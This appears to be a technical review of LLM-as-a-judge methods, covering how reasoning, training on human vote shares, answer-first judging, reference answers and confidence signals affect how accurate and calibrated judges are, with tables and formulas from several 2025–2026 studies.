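Reasoning before answering could affect a judge's top choice, the probabilities it gives the other options, or both. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by giving one model's reasoning to another. They used seven reasoning models and the MNLI, SNLI and αNLI parts of ChaosNLI. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events.

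One model wrote its reasoning, and the researchers inserted that text into a second model in place of the second model's own reasoning. They recorded the probabilities the second model assigned to the possible answers. With seven models in each role, this gave 49 combinations per dataset. For each combination, they measured accuracy against the human majority and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the second model's probabilities and the share of people who chose each answer. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

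They then split the variation across the combinations into a part due to the text, a part due to the model reading it, and a remainder.

| Dataset | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: model | Divergence: text | Divergence: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| αNLI | 99.4% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 76.9% |

The reasoning text almost completely determines how often the top answer is right. The model that reads it has more influence on how closely the probabilities match the share of people who chose each answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute this influence to the model's prior, the tendencies it had before it read the reasoning.

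The 99% figure depends heavily on the end of the reasoning text. When the researchers cut the text short, the first half accounted for 4% of the variation in MNLI accuracy and the first nine tenths for 65%. The full text accounted for 99.5%. Such reasoning often states its conclusion in the last tenth, so to a large extent the second model seems to be adopting an answer that the first has already written down.

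Reasoning does change the probabilities, even though the choice of text explains little of the variation in divergence. Divergence fell in 19 of 21 cases when models used their own reasoning, and in nearly all the mixed pairings. The choice of text can explain little if every text lowers divergence by about the same amount. The differences between models were also small. On MNLI, the seven models ended with divergences between 0.072 and 0.083 when they used their own reasoning.

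On MNLI, five of the seven models became less accurate after reasoning, but four of those five also moved closer to the shares of people who chose each label. None of these tasks involved grading a response, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to LLM judges.

### Two kinds of reasoning and human disagreement

Ni and colleagues included a judging task based on people's preferences between chatbot responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Their other four datasets covered hate speech and three kinds of emotion in online posts. They asked models what percentage of people would choose a given label and told them to consider why people might disagree.

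The study compared three reasoning settings. The first two used models trained from human feedback, one with a chain of thought and one without. The third used DeepSeek-R1 models. These were trained either with rewards for answers that a program can check or on the outputs of a model trained that way. Combining the three settings with five model sizes, two ways of obtaining the percentages, and prompts with and without examples gave 60 setups.

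The table shows the error in the predicted share, from 0 to 1, averaged over the five model sizes. It covers only prompts without examples and cases where the minority cast between a third and a half of the votes.

| Setting | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no chain of thought | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
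| Ordinary model, chain of thought | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Model trained on checkable answers | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |

Chain-of-thought prompting had the lowest error on all five datasets. Across 50 comparisons on these disputed cases, including some that used prompts with examples, models did better with a chain of thought than without one 70% of the time. The models trained on checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, and making the trained models reason for longer rarely helped.

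Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers makes models worse at predicting disagreement, although the table supports a narrower claim. Models trained this way did worse than ordinary models that used a chain of thought, but better than ordinary models that didn't on four of the five datasets. When the prompt included examples, they did worse than both on most datasets.

The models did poorly in all three settings. The minority share was always between a third and a half, so a judge that always answered 50% would have been off by at most 0.167, which is less than every average error in the table. The models therefore tended to predict much more agreement than there was, or to predict the wrong majority. On a random sample of chatbot comparisons, their predictions were also a poor guide to which pairs people would dispute, with a correlation of at most 0.23.

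To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the written guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. V3 took more account of how people's backgrounds might differ. R1's approach could come from training on mathematics and code problems, which have one right answer.

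### Why the two studies may differ

Chen, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning usually brings a model closer to the distribution of human answers, while Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models are often further from it. Both findings can hold because Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the same reasoning model before and after it reasoned, while Ni and colleagues compared a reasoning model with one that had been trained differently. Training on checkable answers could make a model worse at predicting human disagreement, and reasoning could then recover part of the loss.

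The result also depends on which cases are chosen. On Ni and colleagues' random samples, which include many cases where people agree, the models trained on checkable answers had the smaller error in 62% of comparisons. Their disadvantage appeared on the cases where people were closely split. A model that tends to commit to one answer will match the spread of human opinion well only when people mostly agree.

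The studies also obtained the human shares and the model's probabilities differently. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per example, while many examples in the other study have only a handful, so their measured shares are much less precise. Chen, Hu and colleagues read token probabilities, whereas Ni and colleagues' main results come from percentages that the model wrote out. In Ni and colleagues' study, written percentages had a smaller error than the frequencies of ten sampled answers in at least 92% of comparisons, but sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. The best way to query a judge therefore depends on whether the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion or the majority label.

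### Training a judge on people's votes

The most direct remedy is to train the judge on shares. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned small open models to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human shares p and the judge's probabilities q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

When human opinion is split 60/40, a judge that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the majority view has a divergence of 1.18, compared with only 0.02 for a judge that assigns it 0.7. The divergence is therefore large when a judge gives almost no probability to a view that many people hold.

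The training objective also gave some weight to the majority label to keep training stable. A handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of the share of people who would choose each label, so at each step the researchers looked for the small change to those shares that made the judge's error largest, then updated the judge to reduce that error.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B without training, after training on majority labels, and after training on human shares. Accuracy means agreement with the majority label.

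| Dataset | KL, untrained | KL, majority labels | KL, human shares | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 83.5% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 22.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.6% |

On SNLI and MNLI, training on the share of annotators who chose each label, rather than on the majority label, cut the divergence between the model's and the annotators' label distributions by more than half. Accuracy barely changed, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown the improvement.

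The gain on MT-Bench was smaller and had a different source. Without the altered shares, the divergence was 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 from majority labels. Some MT-Bench comparisons have only one vote, which makes the share 0% or 100%, so there was little spread for the judge to learn. The alterations probably helped by discouraging extreme probabilities.

One vote per pair can be enough if the training set is large. Li, Li and colleagues asked a judge to give a probability p and rewarded it with 1 − (p − y)², where y is a single vote recorded as 1 or 0. If people split 60/40 on a pair, answering 1.0 gets an average reward of 0.60 and answering 0.6 gets 0.76, so the judge does best by giving the true share. Training Gemma-2-9B this way with one vote on each of 50,000 prompts reduced the mean squared error in the share from 0.126 to 0.076. Fine-tuning on ten votes for each of 5,000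 prompts reduced it only to 0.097.

Those votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas. The experiment shows that the method can recover a distribution of votes, but that distribution may not match the spread of real people's opinions.

A user may not need to retrain the judge. Lyu and colleagues kept the weights of Qwen2.5-7B fixed and trained a small add-on that adjusts its internal state at one layer. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from human ratings fell from 0.565 to 0.352. Standard calibration, which only transforms the judge's output probabilities, reduced the distance to 0.377, or 88% of the add-on's improvement. The researchers also ran their own version of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It did better than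 the add-on but trained about 88 times as many parameters. For most users with some human votes and access to token probabilities, transforming the output probabilities is the obvious first step.

### Calibrating repeated votes, including ties

When token probabilities aren't informative, as with judges that reason before every verdict, the user can run the judge several times and count its votes. A majority vote ignores how close the count is. It also depends on how often the judge returns a tie, which can vary with small changes in the prompt. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, an ICML 2026 paper by Google researchers, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned ties in 12% to 38% of its votes on the same translation pairs, depending on which of three similar prompts it received.

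Their method learns from labelled examples what a given pattern of votes means. For n votes, of which a favour A, b favour B and c are ties, it calculates two numbers:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{a+1}{b+1} \qquad\qquad t = \ln\frac{c+1}{n+1}$$

The first measures the lead and the second how common ties were. The method then converts them into probabilities:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z} \qquad p(B) = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z} \qquad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\eta_0 + \gamma t}}{Z}$$

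where Z makes the three add up to 1. The researchers fit β, η₀ and γ on 5% of the cases, typically 50 to 100 examples. They treat a reversed preference as twice as bad an error as a mistaken tie. Under that rule, the best verdict is A or B if its probability is above one half, and otherwise a tie.

For example, with β = 1, η₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5, nine votes for A and none for B give A a probability of 0.73, so A wins. Five votes for A and four for B give probabilities of 0.38 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.30 for a tie, so the verdict is a tie, even though the judge never voted for one.

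The table compares the method with a majority vote over 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second column is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

| Task | Most common label | Majority vote | Calibrated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 53.3% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 49.8% | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 49.8% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
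| Chinese–English translation | 41.4% | 53.9% | 60.7% |

The calibrated votes were more accurate on every task, but the 14-point gain on factuality is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "tie" would have come within about 3 points of the calibrated votes. Ties made up 53% of the factuality cases, and the majority vote produced ties in only about 6%. In mathematics and safety, the calibrated votes did far better than always answering "tie", so their accuracy there depended on more than the overall frequency of ties.

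For translation, the majority vote instead produced too many ties, in about 49% of cases compared with 18% for people. Calibration lowered the rate to 33%, which is still too high. Parameters fitted on one task did not always work on another, so it is safer to label some examples from the task at hand.

This method predicts one consensus label per pair, so its probabilities don't estimate the share of people who prefer each response. A user could estimate those shares by fitting the same three parameters to individual people's votes, but the paper does not test this.

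### Choosing the target for the use

If a response is verifiably right or wrong, the judge should aim for the correct verdict, whatever people prefer. The same is true when a written policy decides the case, as it does for many refusals.

Ranking models by majority verdicts and by shares of human preference can produce opposite orders on open-ended questions. Suppose 55% of people prefer model A's response on each of 60 questions, and 90% prefer model B's on each of another 40. By majority verdicts, A wins 60 to 40. By shares, people choose A only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 37% of the time. Majority verdicts show which model wins on more questions. Shares are the better choice for a developer who wants to know which model's responses people would choose more often.

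Vote shares also suit training on preferences. A majority label treats a 60/40 pair the same as a 95/5 pair, so the model learns to avoid both losing responses equally, even though 40% of people preferred one and only 5% preferred the other. Recording the share keeps that difference, but it does not show who holds the minority view, so a developer who needs to serve a particular group still needs votes from that group.

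To measure opinion, the judge has to estimate the share of people who would choose each answer, and the user needs human votes to check those estimates against. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out over many cases. A judge that gives the majority side of every 60/40 split a probability of 1.0 will still report unanimous support after 1,000 pairs. Adding more judges may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that models with similar training can agree because they miss the same things. Lyu and colleagues instead combined a judge's corrected predictions with a limited number of human votes, which made their population estimates more precise.

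## Having the judge answer the task first

If a task has one right answer, the judge can solve the task first and then compare each response with its own answer. Without that answer, it has little to go on except how convincing the response looks. This is why GPT-4 accepted 295 as the answer to the bookshop sum, even though it could solve the sum on its own.

Answer-first judging can take one call to the model or two. With one call, the prompt contains the task x and the response r, and the judge writes its own answer z before it assesses r. With two calls, the judge first sees only the task, and a second prompt then shows it the response next to the answer it gave. The probability of a given answer is

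$$p(z \mid x, r) \text{ with one call} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(z \mid x) \text{ with two}$$

so only the second form guarantees that the response has not influenced the judge's answer. It also lets the user solve each task once and reuse the answer for every response.

### Judges that follow the response in front of them

In the small mathematics experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it solved the problem first. It accepted the fewest when it solved the problem in a separate call, where it couldn't see the candidates' answers and copy their mistakes. Even so, other prompts, including the Arena-Hard leaderboard's, adopted the version in which the judge solves the problem and judges the answers in a single call.

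*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a much larger effect with Qwen3-4B as the judge and problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject the response if uncertain, but only 1.2% when the prompt told it to write a line beginning "My answer:" before any comparison. It could see the response in both cases. The sample had only 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one answer. But the judge also accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, and 97% of right ones, when it solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the responses.

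The wrong answers in this test were unusually convincing, so a judge given the first prompt would probably be fooled somewhat less often on a typical set. The result still suggests that telling a judge to check the answer isn't enough, and that it has to write down its own answer before it starts assessing the response. Extra reasoning may explain part of the effect. In one of Zhou's replications, the judge that solved the problem first had reasoning mode on and could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

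Popular evaluation frameworks don't provide this protection by default. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the judge prompts that come with eight of them. None of the 24 prompts for tasks with a checkable answer made the judge commit to its own answer and then decide by whether the response matched it. Nine included an instruction to work the problem out step by step with the response already in view, similar to the instruction that failed in Zhou's test. All nine share a typing error, which Gozel used to trace them to a single original prompt.

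### Problems that a judge can solve but misjudges

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured how often judges fail to use what they can work out. Their "solve-to-judge gap" is the share of wrong verdicts among the problems that the model solves correctly on its own:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{wrong verdict} \mid \text{right solution})$$

The judge chooses between a right and a wrong response, so guessing would give a gap of 50%. Twelve models with 7 or 32 billion parameters had average gaps of 14% to 37% over three benchmarks.

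The table gives results in per cent for one of the three, a set of competition mathematics problems. (The two R1 models are reasoning models.)

| Judge | Solves alone | Right verdicts | Gap | Right verdicts when shown the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0 | 66.8 | 33.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.8 | 73.0 | 25.3 | 95.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 88.1 | 83.2 | 15.3 | 90.4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 91.2 | 93.2 | 6.9 | 96.3 |

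Being able to solve a problem made almost no difference to how accurately Qwen2.5-7B judged it. The model judged correctly on 66.3% of the problems it could solve and 66.8% of all problems. When the prompt supplied a correct answer, its accuracy reached 94.1%, so it was able to compare a response with a correct answer. In one example, the task was to add the coordinates of a point on a graph. The model correctly got 10 on its own, but as a judge it praised the steps of a response that got 4 and criticised the response that got 10.

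Two of the four judges solved more problems than they judged correctly. They would have done better by picking whichever response matched their own answer, which would have given the right verdict on at least the problems they solved. The gap between solving and judging is much smaller for the R1 models, probably because they tend to solve the problem while reasoning about the verdict. A judge in reasoning mode may therefore gain less from being told to answer first.

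The overall averages overstate the problem, because they include GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of them correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew only about 9% and got the other 23% by luck. A lucky guess doesn't help a model judge, so a gap close to 50% on those questions is what one would expect. (It was 44.5%.)

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging the responses. The model earned a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and another 0.5 for a correct verdict. The average gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Average accuracy on four judging benchmarks, some of which use human preferences, rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

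They also tried each reward separately. The table gives the gap and the accuracy in per cent on two of the benchmarks.

| Training reward | Gap | Accuracy, verifiable correctness | Accuracy, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.3 | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| Right solution only | 44.5 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Right verdict only | 30.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Both | 21.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, because that training didn't encourage it to use its solution when choosing a response. Rewarding only the verdict achieved 6.9 of the 16.2 points. The experiment doesn't show what a user would gain just from prompting a judge to answer the task first, because the untrained model was given an ordinary judging prompt that asked for a short comparison.

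### The limit set by the judge's own accuracy

A judge that relies on its own answer also inherits its own mistakes. Suppose that it accepts a response only if the response matches its answer. Let g be the chance that the judge's answer is right, a the chance that the response is right when the judge is wrong, and s the chance that two wrong answers coincide. There are four cases:

| Judge's answer | Response | Probability | Verdict |
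|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | g | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − g)a | Wrongly rejects |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | (1 − g)(1 − a)s | Wrongly accepts |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | (1 − g)(1 − a)(1 − s) | Correctly rejects |

Adding the first and last rows gives

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1-g)(1-a)(1-s)$$

With a = 0.3 and s = 0.25, a judge that solves 80% of the problems gives the right verdict in 90.5% of cases, and one that solves half of them does so in 76.25%. Accuracy is higher than g, the share of problems the judge solves, because a judge with a wrong answer still rejects most other wrong answers, if only for differing from its own.

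Answering first also changes which kinds of errors the judge makes. With the same values, a judge whose own answer is wrong rejects a right response 30% of the time and accepts a wrong one 17.5% of the time. Its leniency, the share of its errors in which it accepts a wrong response, is 0.175 / 0.475 = 37%. Ordinary judges tend to err in the other direction. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and all of them accepted too many responses, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

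Zhou derived a related limit for wrong responses. A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong response only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong response}) \le 1 - g_w$$

where $g_w$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the response gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the arithmetic problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The 71.9% acceptance rate was ten times that, so the judge that claimed to recompute the answers can't have done so independently. When it did solve them separately, it accepted 1.2%, which implies that its wrong answers coincided with the responses' wrong answers about 17% of the time.

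The value of s depends on the task. If wrong answers are spread evenly, two of them match a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten. They match more often when a problem has one tempting mistake, or when the judge and the model it grades have learned the same misconception.

Answer-first judging is worth using only if it beats what the judge would do otherwise. If its ordinary accuracy is P, matching does better when

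$$g > \frac{P - c}{1 - c} \qquad \text{where } c = (1-a)(1-s)$$

With the values above, c is 0.525. Answering first then helps a judge that is normally right 76% of the time if it can solve about half of the problems, but a judge that is normally right 90% of the time has to solve 79% of them to benefit.

### Eleven judges with and without their own answers

Lin and colleagues tested eleven judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. The judges answered questions from 21 subtasks and then marked three weaker models' responses to the same questions as correct or incorrect.

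Judges appear to do far better on questions that they can answer. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on the questions it answered correctly and 33 on the others. (F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are right with the share of right responses that the judge accepts.) But other models also tend to get those questions right, and a judge that accepts nearly everything looks good when most responses are right. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the response is right:

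$$r_{GV \mid R} = \frac{r_{GV} - r_{GR}\, r_{VR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GR}^2)(1 - r_{VR}^2)}}$$

Here G records whether the judge's own answer is right, V whether its verdict is right, and R whether the response is right.

They published this figure for each judge on three datasets, 33 cases in all. With ordinary chain-of-thought judging, the figure was below 0.3 in 25 cases. When the prompt contained the answer the judge had given in a separate call, it was above 0.5 in 22 cases. Eleven of the 33 cases are creative-writing questions, where it is less clear what a right answer would be. Without those, the figure was below 0.3 in 18 of 22 cases with ordinary chain-of-thought judging, and above 0.5 in 12 of 22 when the prompt contained the judge's own answer.

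Much of this rise follows from the method. If a judge accepts only responses that match its own answer, it will accept a correct response exactly when its own answer is correct. The correlation therefore measures how much the judge relies on its own answer. It will be high for a weak judge too, even if that reliance makes its verdicts worse.

The comparison of F1 scores on MMLU-Pro is more useful for deciding whether to use the method. Judges that answered more than about 50% of the questions correctly did better with their own answers as references, and weaker judges did better with ordinary chain of thought. This fits the formula, which predicts a threshold of 50% for a judge with an ordinary accuracy of about 76%. It isn't an exact test, because F1 ignores correctly rejected responses and because the prompt told the judge to solve the problem again, so it could overrule the reference.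 Lin and colleagues warn that the threshold will differ on other datasets. This follows from the formula, in which the threshold depends on P, a and s.

Zhou found the same split with programming problems. Each judge chose one of 16 candidate programs as the best, and Zhou compared how often the judge approved that program with how often the program worked. Writing a solution first reduced the difference from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

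### When results converge on the judge's mistake

The judge's mistakes matter more when a developer uses its verdicts to decide which responses to keep and improve. Gozel tested this on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two with the highest scores served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which did not affect the scores, checked whether the programs worked.

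The table shows how many of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test, for each of two runs.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Answer-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. The answer-first judge, which had already written its own correct solution, did not make this grading error.

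On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs ended up passing the same two-thirds, even though the judge's scores for them averaged 0.99. In the other run, they recovered to pass 96% of the checks, so programs can converge on the judge's mistake but don't always. On the remaining two tasks, the programs were correct from the first round, so there were no errors for either judge to miss.

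Gozel also asked two judges to solve each task three times. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it all three times. Neither solved the duration task. Haiku was also much harder to fool on the interval task with the ordinary prompt, where only 4 of its 96 programs scored well but failed. A stronger model is therefore not always the better judge for a particular task, and checking is cheap, since the twelve attempts cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

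Given the same figures, the perfect result on the interval task seems to have involved some luck. The judge wrote one solution and used it for all 96 programs. If it solves the task only one time in three, another run could easily have started from a wrong solution. Having the judge solve the task several times would show whether its answers vary, but a judge with a firm misconception would give the same wrong answer every time.

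Four small tasks and one program writer are a narrow basis for general claims. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has an interest in showing that they fail. But Lin and colleagues found the same dependence on the judge's ability with eleven other judges, so the conclusion doesn't rest on this experiment alone.

### References that a person has written or checked

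If the judge is given a correct reference answer, its judgment no longer depends on whether it can solve the task itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) with 160 finance questions and answers written by financial professionals, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts graded 1,200 responses to these questions. Five models then judged pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, using no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

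The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. The first three columns of figures cover questions the judge answered correctly itself, and the last three cover those it got wrong.

| Judge | Right: none | Right: own | Right: human | Wrong: none | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
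| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The judge's own answer improved agreement for all five models when it was right. When it was wrong, agreement fell for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but they are in the direction the formula predicts. Because every pair contains exactly one correct response, the result can't come from easier questions having more correct responses, a problem Lin and colleagues had to correct for. When the judges instead graded one response at a time, their own answers had no consistent effect, whether right or wrong.

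Human-written references helped every judge in both groups, by far the most on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. On those questions, even Qwen2.5-7B with a human-written reference agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

A further comparison suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed were correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with references that a person had altered to contain a mistake. A reference copied from an unrelated question did not lower agreement (0.50), presumably because the judges recognized it as irrelevant. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that users at least check their references, which takes less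 effort than writing them.

Checking the reference answers matters even for established benchmarks. MT-Bench uses GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 answers were either wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Judges don't always follow the reference, even when the prompt tells them to. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges detected that an altered reference was wrong and still graded the response correctly. But a judge that overrides a correct reference can grade the response wrongly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to apply a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. Users whose references contain recent facts or a company's own definitions should therefore test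 whether the judge grades by them.

### Grading the judge's own model

A judge's own answer is least useful as a reference when the judge is grading a response from the same model. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves, a form of self-preference. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. They concluded that using the judge's own answer makes this bias worse than having no reference. Human-written references reduced the bias.

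This follows from the formula, because if a model judging its own response repeats its original answer, the response is always wrong when the judge's answer is wrong (a = 0), and the two wrong answers always match (s = 1). Accuracy then falls to g, and the judge accepts all its own mistakes. In practice a model doesn't always repeat its answer, but anyone grading a model's answers this way should still have a different model or a person supply the reference.

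### Tasks with no single answer

For a travel blog post or a piece of advice, a response can differ completely from the judge's own and still be better. A match is then very weak evidence of quality, so the formula doesn't apply. Gozel left three of the 27 default judge prompts out of the count for this reason. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric instead of an answer before it sees the responses. The closest result so far is that Feng and colleagues improved consistency by using one rubric per question.

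References can do harm when many different responses are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. When the judge saw the original article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain. Without the article, the reference summary did not help. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without it, where guessing scores 0.5. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

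A likely reason is that good summaries can leave out different details, and a judge comparing two of them may treat every difference as an error. That study used references that came with the data, so it didn't directly test answers written by the judge. But a judge's own summary would also differ from the response in what it leaves out, and it could contain mistakes.

The training experiment by Sun and colleagues provides some evidence of a small benefit on open-ended tasks. Where no right answer existed, a separate reward model scored the judge's own response, and the judge earned the extra reward if that score was closer to the better candidate's than to the worse one's. The resulting judge agreed with human preferences 64.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% when training rewarded only the verdict. This 1.6-point difference could be chance, because they tested at most 512 cases from each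 part of a benchmark. RM-R1, a judge of the same size trained on more data and rewarded only for its verdicts, reached 65.2%. When Sun and colleagues trained their judge to answer first using only mathematics problems, its agreement with human preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%.

A judge that writes its own response to an open-ended task may also favour responses like it, counting departures from its structure, tone and choice of points as faults. The evidence for this is indirect, because Krumdick and colleagues measured self-preference on questions with right answers, where favouring its own response means repeating a mistake. A user can test for this bias by having the judge compare responses from its own model with responses from other models, once with the judge's own answer in the prompt and once without. If its own model wins more often with the answer in the prompt, and human votes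 on the same pairs don't support the extra wins, the answer is biasing the verdicts.

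## Asking the judge how confident it is

In the bookshop example, a judge that wrongly prefers Response B replies "B" whether it was nearly certain or could almost as easily have chosen A. A confidence figure would let the user tell these cases apart, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the judge. In most of the studies that compare the options, the judge's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities or the consistency of its answers across repeated runs. However, the stated figure is still usually too high, often by 10 to 50 percentage points.

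### Five ways to get a confidence figure

| Signal | How the user gets it | Calls per verdict | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The judge writes a figure for its own verdict, such as 85 out of 100 | 1 | Nothing |
| Stated probability that A beats B | The judge answers "What is the probability that A is better than B?" | 1 | Nothing |
| Token probability | The user reads the probability of the token that gives the verdict | 1 | Access to token probabilities |
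| Agreement among repeated verdicts | The user runs the same prompt several times and counts the votes | Usually 5 to 16 | Some randomness in sampling |
| Probe | A small classifier reads the judge's internal activations | 1 | The model's weights, and verdicts already known to be right or wrong |

A stated confidence often needs converting to a probability. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number c from 1 to 10 and converted it with (c − 1)/9, so a 10 becomes 1, a 9 becomes 0.89 and a 5 becomes 0.44. Taken literally, a confidence of 0.44 in a yes/no verdict means the opposite verdict is more likely to be right, so the judge should have given that one. Asking for the probability that A beats B avoids this problem. If the judge writes 0.3, its verdict is B and its confidence is 0.7.

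For token probability in a pairwise comparison, the usual formula is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\max(P_A, P_B)}{P_A + P_B}$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.54 to "A", 0.36 to "B" and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. In a variant called P(True), the prompt shows the judge its own verdict and asks whether it is correct, and the method compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues for such methods on the theoretical ground that they read the model's distribution directly, whereas a stated confidence depends on how well the model can report its own uncertainty.

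Agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. With five runs and a yes/no verdict, the only possible values are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

The probe in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, a study by researchers at Meta, is a linear regression:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the last token at one layer of the judge, and ŷ, limited to the range 0 to 1, is the estimated probability that the verdict is right. The researchers chose w and b to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts with known outcomes. Middle layers worked best. The judge doesn't change, so the probe adds almost no computation to each verdict.

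### The case for asking

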